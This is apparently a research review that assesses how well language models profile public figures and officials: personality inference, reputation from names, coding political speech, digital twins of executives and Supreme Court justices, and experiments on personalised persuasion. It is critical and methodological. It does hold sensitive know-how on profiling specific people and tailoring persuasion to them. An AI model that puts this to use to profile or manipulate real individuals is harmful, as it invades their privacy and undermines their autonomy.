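The texts that worked best in these studies were personal, unrehearsed and about the speaker's own life, while most official text is about policy. The closest match to official text in the chatbot experiment is probably the helpful-assistant condition, in which the chatbot asked no personal questions and the correlation was .12. Reaching the .44 correlation would require the official to agree to a long chat with the profiler's chatbot.

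The volunteers also had little reason to mislead anyone, while officials speak to influence an audience and often read out a speechwriter's words. Long unscripted interviews should be better than speeches, for the reasons Hermann gave, but none of these studies tested them.

AI editing could make the problem worse. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that when language models polish people's writing, the content mostly survives but styles become more alike, with variation in writing complexity falling by 21% to 50%. An AI-drafted statement may also carry the model's own apparent personality. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, a study of seven models and 70 people found that chatbot text has its own characteristic traits, and that the models described themselves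 as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did.

Even with ideal text, the correlations would probably be lower among officials, because officials resemble one another more than members of the public do. Suppose a model reaches a correlation of .40 in the general population, and officials vary only 70% as much on the trait. If the model's errors stay the same size, the correlation among officials falls to about .29, which is the more relevant figure for choosing between two candidates for the same ministry.

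A direct test would need officials who have answered a long questionnaire and whose unscripted speech is on record. National leaders won't complete such a questionnaire, but local politicians might. The 138 British politicians in Wyatt and Silvester's study completed a 240-item inventory, and a transcript of a council meeting would contain plenty of unscripted argument.

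## Language models describing named public figures, tested against human judges

Famous people rarely fill in personality questionnaires, so several studies compare a language model's output with other people's opinions of a public figure, or with trained coders' readings of political texts. The correlations are often twice as high as those for private individuals, mainly because these judgments are easier to match than questionnaire answers.

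### Personality from a name

Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, ran the first large test. They started with 300 of the most-viewed public figures on Wikipedia, leaving out anyone born before 1900. Each of 600 online raters scored ten of them for likability and on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. Each public figure received about 19 ratings on average. The researchers dropped 74 people whom fewer than ten raters recognised, leaving 226.

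GPT-3 received only the names. It represents a name as a list of 12,288 numbers, and names that appear in similar contexts in its training text get similar numbers. Cao and Kosinski fitted a regression that predicts the average human rating from these numbers, and tested it on people left out of the fitting. The correlations between predictions and ratings ranged from .78 for extraversion to .88 for openness after correction for attenuation, and from .70 to .80 before it.

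Much of this comes from whether people like the person. The table gives uncorrected correlations.

| Trait | Model's prediction with human rating | Likability with human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .80 | .89 |
| Openness | .79 | .62 |
| Emotional stability | .77 | .75 |
| Conscientiousness | .72 | .62 |
| Extraversion | .70 | .16 |

The raters' liking for each figure predicted the agreeableness ratings better than the model did. Cao and Kosinski therefore removed the part of each rating that likability, gender and year of birth could explain. The model's predictions still correlated with the remainder, from .53 for emotional stability to .70 for extraversion (.43 to .61 uncorrected). So GPT-3's representation of a name contains information about particular traits as well as general popularity.

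However, the researchers didn't control for profession, although they acknowledge that it seems to be linked to the predictions. The people with the highest predicted openness are mostly musicians and other entertainers, such as David Bowie and Lady Gaga. The ten with the lowest are Queen Elizabeth II and nine politicians or dictators. A model could do well just by reflecting the common view that rock singers are more open-minded than heads of government. Such stereotype accuracy wouldn't help anyone tell one head of government from another.

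The sample's range, from Mother Teresa to Charles Manson, also raises the correlation. Politicians' reputations presumably differ much less. If they vary half as much and the model's errors stay the same size, a correlation of .80 would fall to about .55 among politicians.

### Asking ChatGPT directly

Later that year, *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) tested ChatGPT-4 on the same 226 people without the regression. The model answered the ten-item questionnaire about each person, one question at a time, and was given no human ratings to learn from. Correlations between its scores and the average human ratings ranged from .76 for openness to .87 for agreeableness. With correlations of this size, the model would place someone on the correct side of the median for public reputation 77% to 84% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5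 did much worse on some traits, with correlations from .25 to .77.

ChatGPT-4 also predicted the average rating better than individual raters did, whose ratings correlated with that average at .56 to .66. The comparison favors the model because a single rater has personal likes and dislikes, while the model's training text combines the opinions of many writers. The model is a cheap substitute for an opinion survey, which is useful to a campaign manager who wants to know how voters see a candidate.

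### Reputation and the person

Cao and Kosinski asked ChatGPT-4 how far "most people" would agree with each description. The criterion was therefore perceived personality, which news stories, biographies and social media posts also record. A model could do well on this test without any information about what the person is like in private.

Both studies' models put the Zodiac Killer among the least agreeable and least extraverted people in the sample. The police never identified this murderer, so nobody can say how extraverted he was. The models reproduced the impression people have of him.

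The training data usually contains little or no text about private individuals, so a model has to infer their personality from what they write. Cao and Kosinski put the usual accuracy at about .40 when models predict people's self-reports from their own language. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, also found only moderate accuracy when they compared ChatGPT-4's scores for written texts with the writers' self-assessments. Part of the gap is also statistical, because an average of many ratings contains less random error than one person's questionnaire.

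A reputation may still contain some truth. Suppose the public's view of a leader correlates at .40 with the leader's self-report, about as well as the views of friends and relatives do. A model that correlates with the public's view at .87, and has no other information, would correlate with the self-report at .87 × .40 = .35. It would place the leader on the correct side of the median 61% of the time. These figures are probably too high, because the public, unlike friends and relatives, has never met the leader.

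In both studies, the model and the raters also agreed slightly more about people with more Wikipedia views. The correlation was weak, about .15, but everyone in the sample was extremely famous. A deputy minister with two paragraphs on Wikipedia is far less famous, so the studies provide little evidence of how well a model would describe him.

### Coding what politicians say

Birkenmaier and Lechner gave their models sentences to read instead of names. The sentences came from interviews, Facebook posts and parliamentary speeches by 46 leading German politicians from 2017 to 2024. Each sentence could signal agency (here, assertiveness and a claim to lead), communion (empathy and compassion) or neither. A politician's promise, as party leader, to push a policy through no matter who stands in the way is a strong cue of agency, while "We will push this policy forward" is a weak one.

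Three people coded 1,000 sentences, and their agreement on the two traits (Krippendorff's alpha) was between .70 and .78. The researchers then compared five models by their F1 scores on 600 human-labeled sentences.

| Model | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | .77 |
| GPT-4o | .76 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, a small model trained on the labels | .70 |
| Support vector machine, trained on word frequencies | .63 |
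| Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters | about .60 |

With three equally common categories, guessing would score about .33, so the best two models did well. Both are old by late-2026 standards, and newer models may do better.

But at least half of the test sentences contained a cue, and real political text contains far fewer. The human coders found no strong cue in 94% of the 1,000 sentences. Suppose a model catches 80% of cues and wrongly flags 10% of neutral sentences. In 1,000 ordinary sentences, it would find 48 of the 60 real cues but also flag 94 neutral sentences, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The study's results may reflect this problem. The human coders found communion in about 7% of sentences even when they counted weak cues, while DeepSeek-V3 found it in about 6% to 19%, depending on the party.

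The 19% was for the Left party, and the lowest figures were for the far-right Alternative für Deutschland and the liberal Free Democrats. Birkenmaier and Lechner count this pattern as support for their measure, because earlier research links left-wing politics with broader empathy. The pattern may also mean that the measure picks up policy positions. A sentence about helping poor tenants could come from a compassionate politician or from a cold one whose party favours rent control.

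They also applied DeepSeek-V3 to the 2024 debate between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, expecting Trump to signal more agency. Agency accounted for 63% of the cues in Trump's sentences and 41% of those in Harris's, but only about 10% of his sentences contained any cue, compared with 23% of hers. Agency cues therefore appeared in about 6% of his sentences and 9% of hers. His shorter sentences probably explain some of this, but the clearer difference is that he rarely expressed empathy.

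Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, reanalysed this study and two others using other defensible methods. They report that the findings varied with the choice of method. A profile from one model and one prompt does not show this kind of uncertainty.

Birkenmaier and Lechner have good reason to limit their claims to public personality, since the politicians signalled more communion on social media than in interviews. The study compares the models with people who read the same sentences, so it can't show whether a politician who sounds compassionate treats his staff well.

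### Populism and party positions

Models can match experts more closely when the text openly expresses what the researcher wants to measure. In *Populism Meets AI*, Jung, Chatterley and colleagues (2025) tested this with populism, which they define as rhetoric that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. They gave the models an adapted version of human coders' training, including ten example speeches with scores and explanations. The models then scored 12 speeches by leaders from Britain, Turkey and Montenegro on a scale from 0 to 2.

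Scores from GPT-5 with extended reasoning correlated at .97 with the human coders' average and were off by about 0.15 points on a typical speech. Qwen3, a model with downloadable weights, was about as good, while Llama 4 Scout's correlation was only .61. Most models also used too narrow a range of scores, rating speeches with no populism as slightly populist and scoring the most populist speeches too low.

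The .97 correlation depends on very few speeches. The human coders scored the British and Montenegrin speeches close to zero, so most of the variation comes from the four Turkish ones. When the researchers compared only the order of the speeches, GPT-5's correlation fell to .79, which they attribute to the many tied scores. The human scores also come from a public database, so they may have been in some models' training data. If so, part of the agreement reflects leakage (prior exposure to the answers) rather than skill.

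Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues present stronger evidence from party manifestos in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*. Their models summarised each manifesto's position on an issue and then scored that position. Across six issues, including immigration and economic policy, the scores typically correlated with expert surveys at .87 to .92, close to the agreement one would expect between two separate expert surveys. When the analysis was repeated three months later, the new scores correlated with the first set at above .95. Different models also gave consistent results.

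Agreement with experts can't support the claim, in a heading of the study's summary, that models do this "better than experts", because the experts' scores are the standard. The models did outperform traditional hand-coding on coalition agreements, which had no expert scores, but the standard there was a theory of where a coalition's policy should fall between its members' positions.

These results make it more plausible that a current model could also do the coding for leadership trait analysis. They are less encouraging about assessing personality, because a party writes a manifesto to state its positions, while a politician may try to hide his temper. The models' scores diverged from the experts' on decentralisation, and Benoit and colleagues suggest this is because manifestos avoid stating unpopular positions. Of the six issues, decentralisation is the most similar to a leader concealing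 a trait.

### Separating reading from recall

A researcher can check whether a model's score for a famous leader is based on his speech or his reputation by giving the model the same text with and without his name. If the score changes, the name must be responsible, because nothing else differs. Putting a different politician's name on the text makes the test stronger.

Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* before Spain's general election of November 2026. They took 1,075 posts by the leaders of the three main parties and replaced the leaders' and parties' names with placeholders. They had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, play hundreds of invented people with different values and judge whether each person would support the post. They showed it every post four times, once with no author named and once under each leader's name, regardless of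 who wrote it.

Naming Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo as a post's author lowered the average response by 0.10 on a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support). Naming Santiago Abascal, the radical-right leader, lowered it by 0.19. About two-thirds of the answers didn't change. The text of the post had a much larger effect. With no author shown, Abascal's own posts averaged −0.35 and Sánchez's 0.47.

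The study simulates how an audience receives a message. Real voters also respond to names, so the name effect is not necessarily an error there, but it would be in a profile that is supposed to come from the text. Nobody seems to have published this control yet for personality profiles of named leaders.

The reputations a model learns in training also go out of date. Yeste and colleagues compared the simulated people's rankings of the leaders with those in 48 opinion surveys. For right-wing respondents, the rankings matched in every survey through December 2024 but in only 4 of the 20 since then, as these voters moved towards Abascal. The model's training data end in June 2024, which may explain the mismatch, though the timing doesn't prove it. An analyst relying on the model in 2026 would have had a two-year-old picture of Abascal's standing.

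Other studies have changed the names in shorter texts. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports that models gave inconsistent sentiment labels to the same sentence when only the politician's name changed, and that using invented names reduced the inconsistency. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) examines how party labels affect models' coding of political statements, building on earlier research that found human coders use these labels as a shortcut. It therefore makes sense to hide names from human coders too.

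The control can underestimate recall, because a model may recognise the speaker anyway. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of tools for anonymising text, shows how indirect details can identify someone after their name is removed. In the Spanish study, only Sánchez could have written a post that speaks for the government. A keyword search found that 46% of the posts were implausible under at least one of the three names, and the search missed others. Telling the model to ignore what it has learned is not enough either. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) cites research on company earnings calls in which such instructions did not fully remove the influence of later events.

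Testing for recall by removing names can also overestimate it, because the names carry information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had models predict credit downgrades from financial texts. The models did worse with anonymised texts, and their knowledge of what happened later didn't explain the difference. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two models with the highest average scores on a set of general benchmarks also lost the most performance when names were masked. The same could happen with a leader's speech. For example, a minister's praise for "a strong leader" means something very different if the missing name is Stalin rather than Churchill.

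It would help to add a third condition in which the model gets only the name. Cao and Kosinski effectively tested this condition alone. If a model's scores correlated with expert ratings of politicians at .80 when it had only the name, and at .81 when it also had 50 speeches, the speeches would have added almost nothing, even if the profile quoted them often. The researcher could also ask the model to guess who wrote each anonymous text, and report results separately for the texts it identified correctly.

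### From emotion scores to strategic advice

Some researchers offer advice about a leader without first checking the profile. Meng (2025), in *Multimodal AI-based visualization of strategic leaders' emotional dynamics*, analyses Trump's announcement of a 125% tariff on Chinese goods. Meng interprets five still images of Trump's face and rates his emotions out of 5, giving 4.5 each for tension and desire for control, 4.0 each for anger and anxiety, and 3.5 for confidence. Meng then advises governments on when to ease tensions and when to seek concessions.

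Meng presents these scores without a second rater or any ordinary footage of Trump for comparison, then gives the advice. Trump's eyes are closed in one of the five images, which Meng takes as a sign of real decision-making pressure and a possible opening for diplomacy, but Trump may have been blinking.

The paper also says it "proves" a stable time lag between Trump's facial expressions and his policy language, but it covers only one event. It describes him from the start as narcissistic and increasingly rigid with age, then interprets his face based on that description. A simple check would be to mix the five images with stills from his other interviews and see whether raters who didn't know the occasion rated the five higher for tension and anger.

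## Language models simulating specific people, tested against their actual answers

A model can describe a politician's reputation correctly and still be wrong about how he would answer a question. Researchers can check this more directly with digital twins, by asking the model and the person it imitates the same questions and comparing the answers. It is difficult to get answers from powerful people, and to get ones that weren't already in the model's training data.

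The best source so far is a quarterly survey in which Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks ask chief financial officers (CFOs) to rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. The organisers never release individual answers. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict 6,075 of these answers, given by CFOs of public companies between 2002 and 2025.

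The prompt contained the date, the executive's name and job title, and company facts such as industry, revenue and credit rating. The model could also search the web but was told to use nothing dated after the survey. If the executive had taken part before, the prompt listed up to 12 of their answers from the previous three years, along with the average. The model answered as the executive three times, giving a number each time, and the researchers used the mean.

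### How close the model came

Across all 6,075 cases, the model's scores explained 27% of the variation in the real scores (R² = .27, equivalent to a correlation of r = .52 with a single predictor). The fit depended heavily on how many earlier answers the prompt contained.

| Question and executives | Variation explained | Correlation | Chance of the correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
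| US economy, no earlier answers | 10% | .32 | 60% |
| US economy, one to three earlier answers | 33% | .58 | 70% |
| US economy, more than three earlier answers | 49% | .70 | 75% |
| Own company's prospects, everyone | 24% | .49 | 66% |
| Own company's revenue growth, everyone | 7% | .27 | 59% |

Information about individual executives probably accounts for very little of the 10%. Graham and colleagues reran 3,594 cases with parts of the prompt removed. When the model was given web search and the date, but no earlier answers and no profile, its scores explained 9.5% of the variation. Adding the full profile, including the executive's name and company, raised this to 9.6%.

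The model seems to have inferred the state of the economy on that date and given almost everyone the corresponding score. A company's details may be a poor guide to how its finance chief sees the national economy, which would make this question hard to answer from a profile. But the result also suggests that telling a model who someone is may do little to improve its predictions.

A prompt with only the date and the executive's earlier answers explained 31%. Adding the profile and web search raised this to 38%, so public information did help once the model also had the executive's earlier answers.

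### Why the first-time respondents sounded alike

In a typical quarter, the real answers had a standard deviation of 16.5 points. The simulated answers were 90% as spread out as the real ones for executives whose earlier answers were in the prompt, but only 26% as spread out for first-time respondents, a standard deviation of about 4 points.

A narrow spread can be appropriate. A forecaster who knows nothing about an executive should predict the average. More generally, squared error is smallest when the spread of the predictions equals the spread of the real answers multiplied by the correlation between the two, so with a correlation of .32 the predictions should have about a third of the real spread. But readers may mistake an answer written in a named executive's voice for information about that executive, when the model would have written nearly the same thing for anyone else.

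A wide spread doesn't prove accuracy either, since random numbers can have any spread. Among executives with more than three earlier answers, the model somewhat exaggerated the differences between them. When it rated one executive 10 points above another, the real gap averaged about 7 points.

Someone profiling a foreign minister usually faces the same problem the model had with a first-time respondent. They may have hundreds of the minister's speeches, but they rarely have a private record of the minister's honest answers to the question they want to predict. Graham and colleagues didn't put speeches or interviews in the prompt, though the model could search for them. Giving the model a well-chosen archive might therefore raise the figure above 10%, but their study gives no reason to expect it to approach 49%.

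### Would a simple average do as well?

Predicting from earlier answers may not require a language model. If any two answers by the same executive correlated at .50, one earlier answer would explain 25% of the variation in the next, the average of two would explain 33%, and the average of eight 44%. The model's figures were 33% and 49%, and its prompt already included the average.

Graham and colleagues checked whether the model was merely repeating the previous quarter's answer. When they put that answer and the model's score into the same regression, the model's score remained a strong predictor. They conclude that the model does more with the history than repeat the last answer. But the model had up to 12 answers, and the regression controlled for only one. An average of several answers would also predict better than the latest one, so the fair comparison is with the executive's own average.

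There is better evidence that the model's scores track changes in an executive's mood. Another regression removes each company's average over the years and each quarter's average across companies, so it tests whether the model's score rises when an executive is more cheerful than usual. A 10-point rise in the model's score went with a rise of about 3 points in the real one. The regression explains 49% of the variation, but that figure includes what the company and quarter averages explain, and much of it must come from them.

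The revenue growth result matters more for predicting decisions, because expected revenue growth is a concrete forecast that companies plan around. An optimism score partly reflects how a person uses a 0 to 100 scale, and an executive who always answers 70 is easy to predict without any insight into their thinking. The model's scores explained only 7% of the variation in expected revenue growth, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant in the 901 cases where the executive had also answered in the previous quarter. Graham and colleagues point out that growth forecasts are much more volatile than optimism, and that executives know about orders and costs that outsiders can't see.

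### Leakage and the cutoff date

GPT-5.4 can't have been trained on the individual answers, which is the study's main strength. The answers were never public, and Duke's contract with OpenAI bars it from training on the survey data.

The model's answers may still reflect hindsight, because it was trained on text written long after most of the surveys. When it simulates an executive in early 2008, for example, it may associate that year with a financial crisis. Graham and colleagues instructed the model to ignore anything after the cutoff, but similar instructions did not completely remove hindsight in the earnings-call research mentioned earlier.

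One informal check comes from the first survey of 2020, for which the cutoff was 14 February, a few weeks before the pandemic shut down much of the economy. The model's scores showed no fall in optimism, and neither did the real executives'. This is reassuring, but it covers only one quarter. Many prompts also included the executive's earlier, optimistic answers, with an instruction to stay close to them unless new information clearly supported a different answer, which would have kept the scores up anyway.

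The survey's quarterly reports are also public, so the model's training data may have included how optimistic finance chiefs were on average. That could make the model look better than it is at tracking average optimism from quarter to quarter. But those averages can't explain how it distinguished between executives within the same quarter, which it also did well when given their earlier answers.

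Web search doesn't seem to have been an important source of leakage. Gemma 4, which the researchers ran on their own computers without search, explained 26% of the variation, almost the same as GPT-5.4. Graham and colleagues still say they can't rule out indirect contamination. They suggest training models only on text from before each survey, or running the twins live alongside future surveys.

### Chief executives who never took the test

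In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to what an outside profiler would do. They collected interviews, news articles and annual-report messages from 181 chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies. Software then scored each executive's words on five moral foundations (concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity).

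For 25 of the executives, the researchers built four virtual versions, each from different information:

- age, gender, education and career
- the executive's own texts
- the five moral scores, with the personal details
- the moral scores and the texts together

All the versions filled in a standard questionnaire about the same five foundations. The version with the scores and personal details matched the software's scores best, with correlations from .60 to .67 on four foundations and .18 on authority. The versions built from personal details or texts alone showed little consistent agreement.

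The best version's prompt contained the right answers, so its correlations measure how well a model can turn a score for loyalty into questionnaire answers about loyalty. A correlation of .60 is not especially high for that task, and with 25 executives, its 95% confidence interval runs from about .27 to .80.

The version built only from texts, the one a profiler could use on a minister, failed to reproduce the software's scores. No executive filled in the questionnaire, so it is unclear whether the model's scores or the software's were wrong.

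Garzon-Vico and colleagues then created virtual versions of all 181 executives and gave them moral dilemmas that human participants had answered in an earlier study. The virtual executives' judgements resembled those of the human participants. But those participants weren't the executives, so the result can't show that any virtual executive resembles the real one. If chief executives think differently from most people about sacrificing one person to save others, accurate virtual versions should have differed from the human sample.

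### What "85% accurate" means

The best-known digital twins simulate ordinary Americans. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), reports that twins built from long interviews replicated people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people replicated their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is normalised against people's own consistency and is not the share of answers the twins got right.

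Normalised accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers on a retest and the twin matches 68% of their original answers, the twin's normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. The adjustment is reasonable because a twin shouldn't be marked down when people answer carelessly or change their minds. However, it raises the score of every method, including those that use no information about the person.

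In the latest version of the study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, twice, two weeks apart. Claude Opus 5.5 simulated each participant from different amounts of information. The last two columns below use the study's average scores. In the final column, 0% is the score for giving everyone the most common answer, and 100% is the participants' own consistency between their two sets of answers.

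| Method | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Predictions that ignored the individuals completely would get a normalised accuracy of 75%. Using the interview closed half the gap between that score and people's own consistency, while using age, gender, race and similar details closed almost none of it.

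The interview's content seems to have mattered more than its style. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which remove most of the person's way of speaking, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. The answers to about one in ten survey questions appeared in the interview, and about four in ten could be inferred from it. For example, the model can guess that a full-time student has no supervisor at work. Inferring answers this way is useful, but it is a different skill from detecting motives in someone's choice of words, and it requires the person to spend two hours answering personal questions.

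### Personality scores and real money

Park and colleagues also report correlations for the Big Five, from .73 for twins built from demographics to .86 for those built from interviews and surveys. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) note in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that Park's group calculates these correlations across questions for each person, not across people for each question. They may therefore not be comparable to the correlations of .30 or .40 that other researchers get from people's writing.

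As with Hermann's figure of 0.84, the problem is that a generic profile can score well. The demographic twins had a correlation of .73, but they were off by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, no better than giving everyone the average score. The interviews and surveys cut the error to 0.47, so they added some information about the individual.

The twins did not improve predictions of what people did with money. Participants played five economic games for real payments, choosing, for example, how much to share with a stranger or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins generally behaved more like textbook profit-maximisers than the participants did.

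Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Sharing a few dollars in a game is very different from negotiating a treaty, but the games are the part of the study most like a decision, and the two-hour interviews didn't improve predictions of how people played them.

### High accuracy, weak correlation

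Peng and colleagues tested language-model twins of specific people on questions deliberately unlike the ones used to build the twins. The people had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and backgrounds. In 19 new studies, 1,784 of them and their twins answered questions on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation, giving 164 outcomes to compare.

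Accuracy depended on how close the answer of the twin, the model simulating a person, was to that person's own answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one-sixth of the range and scores .833.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | .629 | .00 |
| Nothing about the person | .734 | .08 |
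| Demographics | .746 | .15 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | .748 | .20 |

The model's accuracy of .748 was only slightly higher than the .734 it scored with no information about the person. Most answers to most questions are near the middle or a common view, so a model that always gives a typical answer is usually close.

The correlation measures how well the twins' answers distinguish one person from another. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this differs from accuracy with two people of similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both give a 3, while twins built from the full record might give a 3 and a 5. Every answer is off by one point, so the two pairs are equally accurate, but only the second shows which person feels less in control. On the actual question behind this example, the full record raised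 the correlation from .11 to .56 but accuracy only from .89 to .91.

That question was unusually favourable. At the average correlation of .20, a twin would put someone on the correct side of the median about 56% of the time. Random error in single survey answers lowers the correlation, but probably not enough to hide a strong one. The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, an old model, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found no clear improvement.

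The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, which describes most ministers. But the twins' answers correlated less well with people's actual answers on political questions and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than the others, and officials regularly face both kinds.

The studies also found what looks like leakage. People tend to stay with whatever option is already selected, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment that the model had probably read about, but not in a new one designed to produce it. Testing the twins only on famous experiments would have made them seem to behave much more like people than they did.

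### Why a household survey did better

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reported much higher correlations for 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. Three models with downloadable weights were given up to 766 of each person's answers and predicted 183 others. The best correlation was .59, three times Peng's average, and the best accuracy was 78.8%. One of the models was 65% to 66% accurate with no personal information.

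Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that each question in the German survey provides more information about a person than each question in the American data did. A simpler explanation is that the answers were easier to predict. They chose the 183 test questions at random from the same survey, after removing near-duplicates. About 22% concerned migration and integration, 16% housing and household equipment, and 15% employment. Fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. Someone's answers about their job and their arrival in Germany help a lot in predicting other facts about their life, but much less in predicting what they would do in an unfamiliar situation.

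The German twins also show that a realistic spread of answers doesn't require much knowledge of individuals. With only demographic information, the twins' answers varied on average 0.98 times as much as people's real answers, but their correlations with those answers were between .25 and .36.

The results of these studies seem to depend mainly on how closely the question resembles the information in the prompt. An executive's earlier optimism predicts their later optimism, and facts about a household predict other facts about it. The correlation falls to about .20 when the questions are new.

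Social media posts helped even less in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4 and three open models read people's Facebook posts and answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each person would. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and more text didn't reliably help. For people with very high or very low scores, the models' answers often stayed near the middle of the scale. Unusual leaders are the ones most worth profiling, so this would be a serious weakness if it persists in newer models.

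### Predicting Supreme Court justices

Unlike most ministers, judges leave a long public record of their decisions and the reasons for them. Lawyers already read a judge's past opinions to guess how the next case will go. But a model's training data may include the outcomes of published cases, and *Judge AI* (2026) cites this contamination risk as a reason to prefer controlled experiments.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could predict the answers of unnamed US Supreme Court justices in 110 cases where the justices had split into two camps. The models first read each justice's earlier opinions and rated them on 14 questions, such as whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose. They then received only the facts of a new case, the legal question and the averaged ratings of an unnamed justice, and predicted whether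 that justice would answer yes or no.

The leakage was serious. In the control condition, the models were given no ratings but still gave the Court's actual answer 91% of the time. Always choosing the more common of yes and no would have matched it only 57% of the time. The justices themselves disagreed on these cases, so the models were probably remembering the rulings.

The design partly corrects for this. Each case has one justice from the majority and one from the dissent, who gave opposite answers, so a model that only repeats the ruling from memory gets exactly half right. With the ratings, average accuracy rose to 61.7%, and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%. The improvement came entirely from the dissenters, for whom accuracy rose from 9% to 41%, while accuracy for the majority justices fell from 91% to 83%.

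The models may also have used memorized case outcomes, which the design doesn't prevent. If a model has learned that the conservative justices won a case and the liberal ones dissented, it can answer correctly by inferring from the ratings which camp the unnamed justice belongs to, without predicting how that justice reasons. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that models may have learned about the cases and the justices in training, and propose testing them on unfamiliar cases and altered profiles.

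Removing the one rating explicitly about political ideology reduced the gain only slightly, to about 10 percentage points. But several other ratings, such as whether the law should correct structural disadvantages, also divide liberals from conservatives. A useful comparison would be a forecaster who knows only which party's president appointed each justice. If that forecaster did as well as the models, the ratings would have provided only stereotype accuracy about conservative and liberal judges, and nothing specific to the individual.

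Nobody appears to have published a test on named legislators, central bankers or heads of government that deals with leakage even this well, so there is no comparable figure for tools like the CIA's chatbot of foreign leaders. Courts and central banks would be the easiest places to start, because they announce in advance which questions they will decide and usually publish how each member voted. A researcher could record a twin's predictions before the vote, so that the result could not be in the model's training data.

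## Experiments on whether a profile makes persuasion more effective

Someone who can predict an official's answer may also want to change it. Several research teams have tested whether language models are more persuasive when given information about the person they are trying to persuade. The published results range from a large advantage to no advantage, mainly because the studies compare different things.

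### Three effects that are easy to confuse

A model may persuade someone because its arguments are strong, because it has information about the kind of person it is addressing, or because it has information about that particular individual. Experiments need a separate comparison to measure each effect.

| Effect | Message to test | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| General persuasiveness | A generic message from the model | No message, or a chat about something else |
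| Knowing the group | A message written for the target's age, party or other group | A generic message from the same model |
| Knowing the individual | A message written from the target's own profile | A message from the same model, written from the profile of someone else in the same group |

Many studies compare a message that matches the target with one written for a very different person. This can make personalisation look useful when it isn't, because the mismatched message may do worse than a generic one.

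*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four political issues for 8,587 Americans, who had first supplied facts such as their age, religion, occupation and party. Averaged over the issues, generic messages raised support by 6.20 percentage points compared with no message, messages based on the reader's true attributes by 4.83 points, and messages based on false attributes by 3.12 points.

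The matched messages did 1.7 points better than the mismatched ones but 1.4 points worse than the generic ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but without the generic messages the experiment would have looked mildly encouraging for personalisation. The reported P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for matched against generic messages, so any gain from matching is probably too small to be useful.

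Messages based on nine attributes were also no more persuasive than messages based on one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument may be the same for most people, or that GPT-4 may misjudge what different groups think and write to a stereotype. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with the two critics that their result doesn't rule out a benefit from AI personalisation, since they tested one model with one set of instructions.

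### Matching messages to personality

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz had reason to object, because their own group had found a benefit from personalization. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, 120 people compared iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for opposite personalities, such as enthusiastic extraverts and quiet introverts. More extraverted people tended to prefer the advertisement written for extraverts (standardised coefficient .40). The effect also appeared for openness (.36) and conscientiousness (.29), but not for agreeableness.

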